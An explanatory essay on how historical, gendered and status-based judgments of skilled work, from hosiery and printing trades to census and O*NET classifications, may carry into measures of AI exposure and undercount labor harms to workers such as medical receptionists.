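# How Social Definitions of Skilled Work Shape Which AI Labor Harms Are Measured

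## What skill, exposure and displacement mean

Skilled work usually means work that takes training or practice to do well. Governments, employers and trade unions have long sorted jobs into skilled, semi-skilled and unskilled, and sociologists have argued for decades that the sorting depends partly on who does the job. Recently, economists and computer scientists have begun to estimate which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) could change or replace. Most start from official descriptions of jobs and from ratings of what those jobs require. If older judgments about skill shaped the descriptions and ratings, they may also affect the estimates and, in turn, who is counted as losing work to AI.

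### One job at a reception desk

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of tasks, skills and working conditions for more than 900 occupations, covers medical receptionists under the broader heading *Medical Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*. The O*NET OnLine entry lists 15 tasks. Answering telephones and directing calls is rated most important, and other tasks include scheduling appointments, completing insurance forms, greeting visitors and keeping records. None is about deciding which patient most urgently needs a doctor. The entry places the occupation in the band "Very Little to Some Preparation Needed", whose examples include dishwashers, security guards and dental laboratory technicians.

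Research on British general practices, where family doctors work, describes a similar job more fully. In *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, Ban, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 UK studies. They note that practices still advertise the receptionist's post as non-clinical office work. But when a practice has too few appointments, the receptionist often decides who gets one by judging clinical need. Receptionists also handle repeat prescriptions and pass on blood test results. In two of the studies, doctors still regarded the duties that had developed around appointment booking as non-clinical.

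The receptionists themselves are less sure of that. Litchfield, Burrows and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the invisible workforce*, surveyed 70 of them in 2016 and 2017, all but one of them women. Of these, 57 percent said part of their work called for medical knowledge, but only 26 percent had received training in basic triage, the ranking of patients by urgency. The researchers had wanted 383 respondents and warn that their sample may not represent the occupation, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

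Some of the gap between the American entry and the British studies may have an innocent explanation, because the two countries organize primary care differently. However, Ban and colleagues cite research in which American receptionists also help assess patients. The O*NET heading also covers ten reported job titles, including ward clerk and medical secretary, and a list meant to fit all ten could easily leave out something that only receptionists do. Hoverd, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the contextual and causal factors shaping the work of receptionists*, put receptionists and medical secretaries in separate groups because receptionists deal directly with patients and secretaries mostly work in the back office.

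Still, the American entry doesn't quite fit its preparation band. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" has an importance score of 76 out of 100, and "Assisting and Caring for Others" has a score of 77. Asked what schooling a new hire needs, 48 percent of respondents said a high school diploma, but 46 percent said a post-secondary certificate or an associate's degree.

In *What is Skill?*, the economist Francis Green (2011) treats skill as a quality of a person and uses "job skill" for what a job demands of whoever holds it. He also describes how social power can make a job's standing differ from its real demands, so that "skilled" becomes a title some groups manage to claim and others don't.

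Patient reception work shows how these meanings of skill differ. Ten of the 70 people surveyed by Litchfield and colleagues had a university degree, which describes those workers' education but doesn't change how difficult the job is. Anyone who does it has to rank patients by urgency. O*NET puts the job in the same preparation band as dishwashing, and that band is a public grading, the closest O*NET comes to calling a job skilled or unskilled.

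The *task content* of a job is its activities and the abilities they require. The *skill label* is the job's public or official classification as skilled, semi-skilled or unskilled. A job suffers from *undervaluation* when, because of who does the work, its pay or skill rating is lower than its task content warrants. The receptionist's skill label fits the job's duties badly, but this doesn't prove undervaluation, because the cause could be an out-of-date description or an overly broad category rather than prejudice.

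### From the desk to the employment statistics

A *task* is a single activity within a job, such as booking an appointment. An *occupation* is a group of jobs with similar tasks, and an *occupational classification* is an official scheme for sorting jobs into such groups. The best-known international scheme, described in Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)*, groups jobs by their tasks and duties. Some statistical offices then rank the groups. In Statistics Netherlands' *Occupational skill level* (2020), a higher level means more complex tasks of wider scope and more required education. It is common to combine task content and schooling in this way. Findlay (2019), in *Skills and the social value of work*, observes that researchers usually measure skill by qualifications and occupation, and less often by examining tasks.

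Between a receptionist's morning and a published figure on AI and jobs there are usually five steps:

1. Someone does the work.
2. Someone else describes it, in a job description or a list of task statements.
3. Workers or analysts rate the description, for instance on how important each task is or how much ability it takes.
4. Researchers use the description and the ratings to score the occupation for exposure to AI.
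5. Researchers match the score to data on employment, to see whether exposed occupations are losing jobs.

*Exposure* is the degree to which AI could speed up or perform an occupation's tasks, and is not a forecast of job loss. A program that drafts letters exposes a medical secretary's work whether the clinic then cuts the post or sends more letters. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) distinguish automation, where AI acts without human approval, from augmentation, where it helps a person who stays responsible for the decisions. Many exposure scores do not separate the two.

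Much of the skill in a job can go unrecorded when someone first writes down what the work involves. *Stages of the social construction of skill* (2015), a review of the debate over service skills, begins with the detection and naming of a skill in a job-analysis interview. Recognition in qualifications and job descriptions comes next, and better pay may or may not follow. A receptionist who tells the interviewer "I book the appointments" is telling the truth, but her answer leaves out the triage she does. The people who later rate and score the occupation will mostly rely on that account, without observing the work themselves.

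Matching scores to employment data loses more detail. Putka and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Fossen and Sorgner gave individual workers the scores of their occupations and linked them to a large US household survey, so everyone under the same occupational heading got the same score. Under the O*NET entry above, a receptionist who sorts urgent calls all day and a secretary who transcribes recordings would count as equally exposed.

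Much of the field depends on the same descriptions. Putka and colleagues, writing for the O*NET program in June 2026, examined 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 of them (84 percent) used O*NET data in some way. They chose the 19 to represent the range of methods, so the share may not hold for the literature as a whole. One of the three authors works for the center that develops O*NET, and they treat the database as a gold standard. Even so, their count is a reason for caution when studies agree, because two exposure scores that rank receptionists alike support each other less if both are based on the same 15 sentences.

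Researchers use different parts of O*NET, though, so a gap in one part doesn't necessarily affect every measure. Some score the task statements. Kochhar (2023), whose method Putka and colleagues summarize, instead scored 41 general work activities and weighted them by their importance in each occupation. The task statements omit the receptionist's triage, but the general activities include making decisions, with its rating of 76.

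These scores have practical uses. Eurostat lists vocational training and guidance among the purposes of the international classification, alongside statistics and recruitment. Putka and colleagues propose 16 AI indices for O*NET, many of them for display on an occupation's public page, to inform workers, employers, researchers and policymakers. They don't explain how to combine the 16 into a decision. But an agency that can afford to retrain only some workers needs a ranking of occupations, and exposure scores supply one. If a score is too low, people who need help may wait for it, and if it is too high, a careers adviser may steer people away from a job that AI cannot do.

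### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry that AI research overlooks the losses of low-status workers combines three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

**The labeling claim** is that skill labels follow status and gender as well as task content. Phillips and Taylor (1980) made the classic feminist case for it in *Sex and skill*, and Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, writes that very complex work often counts as unskilled because low-status groups do it. The claim can be tested in a given case by comparing two jobs with similar task content, one done mostly by women and the other mostly by men. If the labels differ and nothing in the work explains the difference, the comparison supports the claim. A label that changes after a union campaign, while the tasks stay the same, would also support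 it. If careful study finds a real difference in difficulty between the two jobs, the comparison no longer supports the claim.

Researchers need to measure a job's task content independently of its skill label, which is difficult. Green calls complexity "a frankly fuzzy concept" and points out that people who have mastered a complex task may do it almost without thinking, so it looks easy. He adds that measures of complexity have often come from expert systems such as O*NET and its predecessor. A researcher who checks skill labels against O*NET ratings may therefore be comparing one social judgment with another. Green still thinks thorough analysis of what a job involves can expose a biased label, so direct observation of work, as in some of the British studies of receptionists, is more useful here than another set of ratings.

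**The inheritance claim** is that measures of AI exposure carry those skill labels forward. It could be false even if every label were biased, since a researcher can calculate exposure without using the labels. For example, a score built only from task statements doesn't use the preparation band that includes dishwashers. Bias would then have to enter less obviously, through the choice of which tasks to list and how to rate them.

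A direct test would be to correct a job description and score it again. A researcher could add two statements to the receptionist's 15, one on ranking patients by urgency and one on giving test results, and see whether the exposure score changes. If it hardly changes, the omission doesn't matter for measuring exposure. If it does change, the direction is hard to predict. Leaving out triage made the job look more exposed than it is if AI does triage poorly, and less exposed if AI does it well. Ban and colleagues report that online symptom checkers are expected to take over some of this sorting, though critics fear the loss of what a receptionist knows about individual patients.

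Putka and colleagues suggest that current research may overstate how much of a job AI can do. Existing AI measures largely omit helping and cooperating with colleagues, and effort beyond one's formal duties, and O*NET does not list such behavior for each occupation. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect this behavior less than it affects formal tasks. Their prediction applies to surgeons and engineers too, so it supports the inheritance claim only if the missing behavior makes up a larger share of the jobs that already had low labels.

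**The undercount claim** is that statistics therefore miss some of the harm. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of the chance to enter one, because an employer now gets the work done another way. A receptionist whose practice lays her off after installing an automated telephone system is displaced. So is the school-leaver who would have replaced a retiring receptionist if the practice had not bought the system. An *undercount* is a loss that a measure misses, or weighs less than an equal loss by other workers. A count of layoffs includes the receptionist but not the school-leaver. A total of lost wages gives less weight to workers who were underpaid.

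This claim requires the strongest evidence. It needs a record of job losses that doesn't depend on exposure scores, such as payroll data that follow individual workers, and a finding that the usual measures miss a larger share of losses in undervalued jobs than in others. It also needs evidence that the inherited skill labels cause the undercount, which can have other causes. For example, a count of layoffs omits the school-leaver because she never had the job, and even a perfect description of reception work would not change that.

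A biased description can also overstate a job's exposure rather than hide harm. If the clerical wording of the O*NET entry for receptionists makes them look more exposed than they are, they may get more attention from researchers and retraining programs than their tasks justify. The labeling and inheritance claims would then be true of receptionists, but the undercount claim would be false.

Employers' misunderstanding of a job can also lead to displacement. Hoverd and colleagues worry that people will assume AI can replace receptionists before properly understanding their work. A practice manager who thinks the job is answering telephones may buy software that does this and dismiss the receptionist, even though she also does triage. She could therefore lose her job even though an accurate account of her work might have given it a low exposure score.

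## How workplaces and censuses decided which work was skilled

Evidence for the labeling claim comes mostly from factories, and most of it predates the job databases AI researchers use. Historians and sociologists have collected cases in which an employer, a union or a census office graded one job as skilled and a comparable job as semi-skilled or unskilled. The cases vary widely in how carefully anyone compared the actual work, and some of the best known rest on weak comparisons.

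### Phillips and Taylor's argument

Phillips and Taylor wrote *Sex and skill* for a 1979 conference on deskilling, the process by which employers break skilled jobs into simpler ones. The debate drew heavily on *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), in which the American Marxist Harry Braverman argued that managers had been taking judgment and craft knowledge away from workers. His model of a skilled worker was the male craftsman. Phillips and Taylor asked whether jobs labelled skilled had really been harder than the jobs women did.

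*Conceptions of Skill and the Work of Women* (Gaskell, 1983) quotes a claim that the grading of men's and women's jobs "frequently bears little relation to the actual amount of training or ability required". The quoted argument is that women bring their lower standing in society with them to work, and other people then treat whatever they do there as inferior. If that is right, putting men into a woman's job would do a lot to change its skill label, while making the work more difficult would do little.

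One of their cases comes from the British paper-box trade. Women made boxes on hand-fed machines, and employers graded and paid the work as unskilled. Carton-making was more automated and took less concentration, yet employers graded it as semi-skilled. Men worked in carton-making, and the women who made cartons alongside them shared the higher grade. In this case an observer did compare the tasks, at least in how much attention they took, and judged that the lower-graded work took more. Differences in training time or in the consequences of mistakes could still explain part of the gap between the grades.

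In the clothing industry, men and women both worked as sewing machinists, but the men's work counted as skilled and the women's as semi-skilled. Phillips and Taylor drew on research by Bonnie Birnbaum, who traced the difference to immigrant men, including Jewish, Cypriot and Turkish workers. Shut out of other skilled trades, these men took up machining, which was usually women's work, and fought for a skilled grade because they wanted the standing of a breadwinner. Being men helped them win the higher grade. Both groups did the same kind of work, but one machinist may sew a whole coat while another sews the same seam all day, so a fair comparison would have to match workers by task.

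Phillips and Taylor offered all this as questions for other feminists, not as a finished position. One question is whether jobs are labeled low-skilled before or after women enter them. Some evidence goes against their answer. In their introduction to the industrial histories collected in *Women Workers and Technological Change in Europe*, de Groot and Schrover (1995) point to many jobs that employers had already simplified and downgraded before women entered them. Typing in the British civil service is a mixed case. Men and boys did it first, then boys alone, and finally women and girls. It took more training than the hand copying it replaced, but copying already had low prestige and typing inherited it. As Phillips and Taylor would expect, the label didn't reflect the training, but women's arrival hadn't lowered it.

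### Apprenticeships, unions and pay grades

In North America, a skilled manual worker usually means someone who has served an apprenticeship. Gaskell describes how much politics has influenced which jobs have apprenticeships. An English statute of 1563 barred anyone from practicing a craft without at least seven years as an apprentice. Officials seem to have applied it mostly to men's trades. Many women learned spinning, sewing and food processing at home, and these abilities were so common that no group could keep them to itself and charge for them.

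Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rule in 1814, after a long fight between organized craftsmen and manufacturers. Adam Smith had argued that people could learn any trade, even watchmaking, in weeks. The craftsmen regarded their knowledge as property and knew that limiting apprentices kept wages up. Some trades kept enforcing apprenticeships through strikes into the twentieth century. In 1978, women made up 3 percent of apprentices in Canada. Gaskell cites a 1974 study by Briggs, who found few differences in skill between apprenticed jobs and much of the work without apprenticeships, including women's work. Briggs compared job descriptions, so her finding depends on how well they described the work.

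Gaskell also uses this history to criticize Phillips and Taylor, who treated training time as a fair basis for grading jobs and complained that sexual bias distorted the result. She replies that unions and employers also bargain over the length of training, so a long apprenticeship may reflect a strong union rather than a difficult job. Her objection matters for later research because years of required training are one of the most common proxies for skill.

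Unions could also keep women off a machine altogether, as with the spinning mule, which spun many threads at once. De Groot and Schrover report that inventors meant the self-acting version for women, and they follow the historian Maxine Berg in arguing that the spinners' union, rather than the machine, pushed women out. Employers had first preferred men because the early mules took strength to work. Once steam power removed that reason, men said the mule needed an engineer's knowledge, although women had learned to work mules and did so until the 1830s. Male spinners in Lancashire kept a skilled label and high earnings, while women spinners in Glasgow had neither. This comparison doesn't establish, however, that the two groups ran the same machines, made the same yarn or did their own repairs.

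Monthly Review's *On Gender and Class in U.S. Labor History* describes American unions that excluded women or accepted, and even demanded, lower pay for them. Historians disagree about why union men did this. Some stress material interest, since a low-paid wife depends on her husband, while others emphasize psychology and culture.

Employers could base a job's pay grade on who had done it before more than on what it involved. During the First World War, women at Woolwich Arsenal in London took over sewing work in the tailoring shops. By agreement with the union, they got the men's rate because the job had been a skilled man's. Other women handled explosives in the arsenal's "danger buildings". They got the women's rate because local women had done that work before the war. The historian Deborah Thom, who describes both groups in de Groot and Schrover's collection, remarks that the tailoring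 was very like other sewing that women did. She doesn't compare it with the explosives work, so the case is evidence only about how the arsenal set pay.

### Nimble fingers in the hosiery trade

English hosiery, the making of stockings and other knitted goods, offers better evidence on task content because an official inquiry recorded how long its jobs took to learn. The sociologist Harriet Bradley follows the trade from 1812 in her chapter for de Groot and Schrover. At first, families knitted at home on hand-operated frames, and witnesses before Parliament spoke of knitters as men. Nobody in the early reports argued that women were worse at knitting. By the 1840s, when many more women worked in the trade, masters and male knitters commonly described the women as second-rate.

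Some of what they said was true, for reasons that had little to do with ability. Men took the better frames. One knitter told a parliamentary inquiry that he looked for the best jobs for himself because his wife could work only half her time. Women stopped work to cook and look after children, and girls who had to help in the house learned to use the frame more slowly than their brothers.

When steam-powered factories replaced the frames, the explanation changed. Employers and union officials now credited women with special gifts, including quick hands, sharp eyes and patience, and gave them the sewing and finishing work. Linking was generally considered the hardest of the women's jobs. A linker hooked tiny nylon stitches onto the points of a machine to close the toe of a stocking. "Either you are a born linker or you are not," people in the trade said. Some even believed that daughters inherited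 the ability from their mothers. Because the ability was treated as a gift that needed no training, employers could praise the linkers without paying them a craftsman's wage.

In 1946, a Board of Trade working party on the industry found that a linker needed 18 months to reach a reasonable output, while a knitter, usually a man, needed six months to a year. Even so, few linkers earned as much as knitters, and the working party concluded that earnings did not fairly reflect the skill in the various jobs. This is the firmest comparison in the English material, though it covers only learning time and pay. Knitters also minded several machines at once, and by 1946 the union had won them a form of apprenticeship on the heavier ones. Women knitters produced as much per machine as men but earned less because the men had more machines to run.

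Men could also get an easy job classed as skilled. "Countering" meant matching stockings into pairs by color and size, then folding and boxing them. Men kept this work for themselves, and one employer said it took long training and a more accurate eye. Bradley contrasts this with a recorded conversation with a couple who had worked in the trade. The husband counted packing among the men's jobs that weren't skilled, and the wife recalled earning more than he did.

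The women seldom called their work skilled. In Leicester recordings, they describe being quick and moving on to harder machines, while men from the shoe trade talk constantly about skill and its loss. Bradley also interviewed Norah Gamble, a seamer with some 36 years in hosiery factories, whose employer had wanted to send her to Portugal to train a new workforce. Nine other women filled in a questionnaire. Eight said they were highly skilled, but only when Bradley asked, and none had had more than three months' formal training. Nine people are too few to generalize from, but an analyst who recorded only their formal training would miss the years of practice that followed, much as a list of clerical tasks leaves out a receptionist's triage.

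### The same knitting in England and Ontario

If the type of machine determined who was fit to run it, similar machines should have had operators of the same sex everywhere. The historian Joy Parr tested this idea in *Disaggregating the Sexual Division of Labour* (1988) by comparing technically similar knitting jobs in the English east midlands and southern Ontario. The main Canadian employer in her study was Penman's, a hosiery firm in Paris, Ontario. The workers also had something in common, because Penman's helped women emigrate from England to work in its mills, as Parr recounts in *The Gender of Breadwinners* (1990).

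Knitting eventually became a man's job in the east midlands. Up to the 1840s most of the knitters on hand frames there seem to have been men, but in the early factories inspectors in 1863 found women running 2,108 power frames and men 1,955. After the Second World War only a few women in the region worked as knitters. At Penman's, by contrast, women were 41 percent of the knitters Parr traced for 1936 and 36 percent for 1948. Women in the Scottish town of Hawick had also always worked every type of knitting machine, according to Bradley, and in the United States both sexes ran the machines for seamless hose.

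Parr attributes the difference to who had more power. In the east midlands, male unionists did, and they negotiated over which machines women could run and how many. In Ontario, managers did, and they had a different supply of labor to draw on. The two regions also developed different conventions about what to pay people who knew how to set up a machine.

This is the closest thing to a controlled test in the history of skill labels, and it shows that knitting machines did not require men. Parr examined the work closely, down to the make of machine, but the jobs were similar rather than identical. In 1948 women were 48 percent of the Penman's knitters on American circular machines, which knit a tube of fabric, but only 28 percent of those on British ones, so even within one firm men and women tended to run different equipment. In 1936 the women knitters had worked for an average of 14.9 years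 and the men for 23.4, which could explain part of any difference in pay.

The comparison also concerns who got the job, which is separate from whether the job was called skilled. The fact that women ran the knitting machines in Paris doesn't show that Canadians thought less of knitting. The employer there recognized the women as skilled and valuable, but they gained only modestly from it because ideas about men as breadwinners still limited what a skilled woman could expect.

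### Printers, programmers and builders

Newspaper compositors, the men who set type, were still classed as skilled after most of their old task had disappeared. For *Brothers* (1983), Cynthia Cockburn interviewed London compositors as their employers replaced Linotype machines, which cast lines of type in hot metal, with computer typesetting. The new equipment had a keyboard like a typewriter's, and many of the men felt they were being asked to do a woman's job. For some time, their union secured them both the keyboard work and craftsmen's pay. Green notes that the printers kept their status and pay long after the new technology was available, until a reorganization of the whole industry, including relocation, ended both.

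Cockburn separates the skill in the man, the skill the job demands, and the skill label a union can defend. The compositors had all three under the old system. After the change they kept their knowledge and, for a while, their label, though the job required much less of what they knew. Cockburn compares old and new work done by the same men, largely in their own words, and the comparison is convincing because they had every reason to insist that the new work was difficult. It is less direct as evidence about sex. Bradley mentions a better case for that, Siân Reynolds's study of women compositors in Edinburgh, who were expert at the trade and more or less accepted that their work was worth less than men's. They opposed equal pay because they feared that employers would then dismiss them.

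Computer programming, by contrast, gained status. Six women programmed ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, in 1945 and 1946, when engineers considered setting up a calculation clerical work. The women had to learn how the machine worked from its wiring diagrams. Over the next two decades, programming became a well-paid, mostly male profession. Nathan Ensmenger, in *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010), links the change partly to the aptitude and personality tests that employers used to choose trainees, and to programmers' own efforts to professionalize.

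The history doesn't settle whether men's arrival raised the job's standing. Higher pay may have attracted the men. The tasks were also changing, from setting switches and cables to writing large programs in new languages, and nobody graded the work of 1946 and of 1966 on one scale. The work varied less in a case from the British civil service. Mar Hicks's *Programmed Inequality* (2017) describes a woman programmer who, in 1959, trained two newcomers with no computer experience. They went on to management posts, and she became an assistant below them. She evidently knew the technical work better than they did, though their new posts also involved managing people.

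Foreign workers can have even less say over the label. In *Does Skill Make Us Human?* (2021), Natasha Iskander studied migrant construction workers in Qatar, where employers and officials described most of them as unskilled. On building sites she found men learning and practicing demanding trades, such as putting up complicated scaffolding, often with training from the companies that called them unskilled. In Iskander's account, besides affecting pay, the label helped to justify restrictions on where the men could live and whether they could change employers. Her evidence about what the work involved comes from close observation. She doesn't compare the migrants with higher-status workers doing the same job, so it is hard to say how much of the low grading came from nationality and how much from the low standing of building work generally.

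### How the census made the labels official

For a long time governments had no official count of skilled workers. In 1908 a member of the British Parliament asked how many unskilled working men the censuses of 1881 and 1901 had found. The minister replied that the published occupations for England and Wales did not distinguish skilled men from unskilled (Hansard, 1908). By 1961 the census did distinguish them, but someone had to judge how much skill each occupation needed. Its definitions, held by the UK Data Service, put manual workers in the skilled group if their occupation needed "considerable and specific skills" and in the semi-skilled group if it needed "slight but specific skills".

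In the United States, Alba Edwards, who ran the occupation statistics for the four censuses from 1910 to 1940, largely decided which work counted as skilled. He sorted occupations into a few broad groups, including skilled, semi-skilled and unskilled workers. ABC-CLIO's *Occupations for Women* (2020) quotes him explaining that certain occupations were technically skilled, but that census takers had found so many children, young people and women in them "as to render the occupations semiskilled". A researcher's argument that women mostly did less skilled work would therefore be circular if it relied on his groups.

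Edwards's classification offers the most direct evidence of bias in a label in this history, because he gave his reason for it and conceded that the work itself supported the opposite classification. With box-making or knitting, scholars have to infer why a job had a low grade. In Edwards's defense, the U.S. Census Bureau's *1940 Census of Population* presents his scheme as a "social-economic grouping" of the labor force, and who does a job is relevant to mapping social standing. Later users go wrong when they read the groups as a measure of what the work requires.

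Census clerks had their own reasons to record workers in the occupations expected of them. From 1900 each occupation on the punch cards had a code for men, for women or for both, and unusual combinations went back for checking. The historian Margo Conk, whom ABC-CLIO cites, notes that a clerk could avoid trouble by choosing a less surprising code. Supervisors also rechecked the cards of Black people living in the North. Conk notes that most occupations, especially high-status ones, never counted as unusual for native-born white men. In 1940 about 1,500 women reported working for the railroads in jobs such as engineer and mechanic, but the published tables counted them all as tailors or tailoresses.

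Joseph Hill, writing for the Census Bureau in 1929, thought that many of the entries listing women as blacksmiths and locomotive engineers were clerical errors, and he may have been right. But the clerks checking for such errors looked mainly among women and minorities, so their corrections could only make the workforce look more segregated than it was. The checks removed people from occupations in which they had reported working, which is a different fault from that of Edwards's rule, which lowered the grade of an occupation.

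When the U.S. Census Bureau extended his series to 1950, it kept "Dr. Edwards' basic assumptions and estimates" except where firm statistics supported a change, according to its *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950*. The main exception given in the report concerns farm workers. One official's decisions therefore shaped half a century of figures, though this doesn't prove that every grade he lowered stayed low.

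Braverman criticized the same scheme for a different reason. Edwards put factory machine operators in the semi-skilled group, above laborers, and Braverman thought they were there merely because they worked with machines. As factories mechanized, the census therefore recorded a rise in the nation's skill that might not have happened. His best example was that the census graded people who drove motor vehicles above people who drove horses, although he thought harnessing and managing a team was a rarer ability than driving a truck. He was comparing tasks, but he relied only on his readers' sense of what is difficult. Gaskell objects that he replaced the official definition of skill with his own, which took the old crafts as the standard. Researchers who used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), the US government's job database before O*NET, as a separate measure did not find that work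 as a whole had lost skill.

Together, the two criticisms mean that the census erred in both directions. Edwards graded some jobs too low because women did them. If Braverman is right, he also graded machine work too high, and many women worked at machines.

### Whether labels also tracked real ability

These disputes go on partly because the people in them mean different things by skill. The sociologist Paul Attewell (1990), in an article also called *What is Skill?*, distinguishes four accounts:

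- **Positivist:** skill is a property of the work that researchers can measure, for instance by its complexity or by how long it takes to learn.
- **Ethnomethodological:** this approach studies how people manage everyday activities, and finds that even ordinary ones are complicated.
- **Weberian:** named after the sociologist Max Weber, this account looks at how an occupation limits entry and so keeps its services scarce and its prestige high.
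- **Marxist:** what counts is how much of the planning and control of the work stays with the worker.

Different theories of skill emphasize different features of hosiery work. A positivist would treat eighteen months of learning as evidence of skill, while an ethnomethodologist would ask how a "born linker" catches the stitches. A Weberian might notice that framework knitters had a seven-year apprenticeship when two years may have been enough. A Marxist could point to the early hosier who admitted that he often had to let the workman decide how to make a thing because he couldn't describe it exactly. Green, following Attewell, objects to defining skill partly by independence, since work with strict rules can still be complex.

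There is also a good case that many skill labels were deserved. An expert framework knitter had to know how to repair a frame, adapt it to other products, and set up a new one, which could take a week. One employer told Parliament that he could not have set up a machine himself. In *Skill and the English Working Class* (1980), the historian Charles More argued that most British apprentices in the decades before 1914 acquired real ability, and that this explains their skilled status much more than social convention does. Women were sometimes recognized too. De Groot and Schrover cite Swedish dairymaids, who had formal training, as women who ranked as machine operators rather than assistants.

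De Groot and Schrover go to the opposite extreme and deny that anyone can measure skill. That position is hard to reconcile with their own statement that women's jobs in hosiery took at least as much skill as men's. If there is no skill to measure, a job can't be labeled less skilled than it is. Bradley takes the more workable view that some jobs are harder than others and need more knowledge or longer practice, but that bargaining over status and pay can hide the difference.

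One problem with her view is that keeping people out of training does make them less skilled. Union officials who said that women could not repair knitting machines were often right. Women did not attend the technical college classes, although an official report of 1930 admitted that some became very clever at adjusting their machines through practice alone. A higher grade for a knitter who did his own repairs could therefore reflect the work he did, even if men had gained the training unfairly. But linking took longer to learn than knitting and usually paid less, so its lower pay cannot be defended in the same way.

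## Pay and schooling as substitutes for measuring skill

An economist who had only the pay records of the English hosiery trade would have ranked linkers below knitters, although linking took longer to learn. Most research on technology and jobs covers hundreds of occupations, and nobody has timed how long each one takes to learn, so economists use a proxy for skill, usually a worker's schooling, an occupation's average pay or a person's past output.

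### What the substitutes measure well

Labor economists often call workers with a college degree high-skilled and everyone else low-skilled. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), describe the standard model of wage inequality, which has only these two groups. If technology increases the demand for graduates faster than colleges produce them, graduates' pay rises relative to everyone else's. The division is convenient because household surveys have asked about education for decades, and a degree stays the same when an employer cuts someone's pay. It works well for estimating what a degree is worth but less well for judging the skill in a job, since it would count an experienced linker without a degree as low-skilled and a graduate stacking shelves as high-skilled.

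Acemoglu and Autor found that two groups were too few to explain changes in American employment, because employment in jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale had been growing relative to those in the middle. To show this, they ranked occupations by average pay at the start of the period and used each occupation's rank to approximate its skill level. This ranking puts every occupation on one scale and reflects abilities that employers pay for but no certificate records. It is the right tool for identifying which parts of the pay scale are growing.

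Ranking jobs by pay can mislead readers who take the word "skill" literally. Autor and David Dorn used a similar ranking in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), where the service jobs include home health aides and child care workers. Those jobs pay little, but a pay ranking can't show that they require little skill.

Studies of AI tools at work often rank people by past output instead. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced and lower-skilled ones improved most. The study classed agents as lower-skilled if they had done worse than colleagues on speed, problems solved and customer ratings before getting the assistant. In *Navigating the Jagged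 Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly grouped management consultants by their scores on an initial task. Those who scored below average improved by 43 percent with AI, and those who scored above average improved by 17 percent.

This kind of ranking can show whom a tool helps within one job, but not how skilled that job is compared with others. Even the weaker consultants in that experiment are highly skilled by schooling or pay. A report that AI helps "low-skilled workers" most may therefore be about weaker consultants and have no bearing on cleaners or receptionists.

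### What happens to pay when women enter an occupation

Ranking jobs by pay would do little harm if pay closely matched the tasks in each job. Sociologists and economists have tested this mainly by asking why occupations with more women tend to pay less. According to the devaluation theory, employers put a lower value on work because women do it. According to the queuing theory, men leave poorly paid occupations for better jobs, and employers who would rather hire men take women instead. Both theories involve discrimination, but low pay follows women's entry in the first and precedes it in the second.

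Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, used that difference to test them against US census data from 1950 to 2000. They calculated the median hourly pay of full-time workers in each occupation, separately for men and women. A combined median would be lower in occupations with more women even if every occupation paid the same rates, such as $15 to men and $10 to women. In their preferred version they also divided occupations by industry, which gave 653 groups.

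They then compared each group with its own average over the half-century, a technique called fixed effects. This removes the effect of lasting differences between occupations, such as nursing always needing more training than filing. They could then test whether a rise in an occupation's share of women was followed by a fall in its relative pay ten years later. They also adjusted for workers' education, likely years of experience, race and region, and for the occupation's earlier pay.

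When an occupation went from half women to about 73 percent women, its median pay a decade later was roughly 1 to 3 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. (The 73 percent figure comes from the model's use of the logarithm of the ratio of women to men.) In a simpler version of the model, occupations that were at least two-thirds female later paid 6 to 10 percent less than mixed ones. Men in these occupations also lost pay, so the lower pay of individual women doesn't fully explain the result.

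Levanon and colleagues found little support for the queuing theory. Falling pay preceded an influx of women in the 1950s, and again in the 1990s in some versions of the model, but not across the whole period. An earlier study by England and other colleagues, covering only 19 years, had found an effect of women's share on pay mostly when it allowed eight or nine years for pay to respond. A slow response is plausible because employers seldom cut current workers' pay and can more easily offer less to new recruits.

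This is the strongest statistical evidence here that who does a job affects what it pays, but it has a serious gap. The fixed effects remove only differences that stay constant, and Levanon and colleagues had no measure of how the skill demands of jobs changed, because officials had updated the DOT's ratings only twice. If employers simplified a job as women came in and then lowered its pay, the pay cut would appear in the model as devaluation. Levanon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart. The industrial histories show that employers did sometimes simplify work around the time women took it up.

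The effect is too small to justify dismissing pay altogether as a guide to skill. In the census data, the raw correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median pay ran from about -0.15 to -0.25, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Most differences in pay between occupations therefore have other sources. A pay ranking will usually put surgeons above filing clerks for sound reasons, and errors of 6 or 10 percent matter most between jobs with similar pay.

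### The dispute over specialized training

Levanon and colleagues mention a minority of researchers who compared occupations at a single point in time and found no link between an occupation's share of women and its pay once they accounted for other differences. One was the sociologist Tony Tam, who attributed the pay differences to specialized training in *Sex Segregation and Occupational Gender Inequality in the United States* (1997). He argued that some jobs take years of preparation that is of little use elsewhere, so employers have to pay more to make it worthwhile. In his account, women who expect to leave work for a time to raise children have less reason to invest in such training, so more of them choose jobs with shorter or more general preparation.

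Tam added the DOT's figures for the length of specialized training to survey data on individual workers. When the model included training time and a few facts about the workers, the pay penalty for working in a female-dominated occupation disappeared.

Paula England, Joan Hermsen and David Cotter replied in 2000 that he had left out jobs' requirements for general education, such as reading, writing and mathematics, which the DOT rated separately. Women's jobs tended to require more general education than men's jobs with the same amount of specialized training. When England and her colleagues added it to the model, the penalty reappeared.

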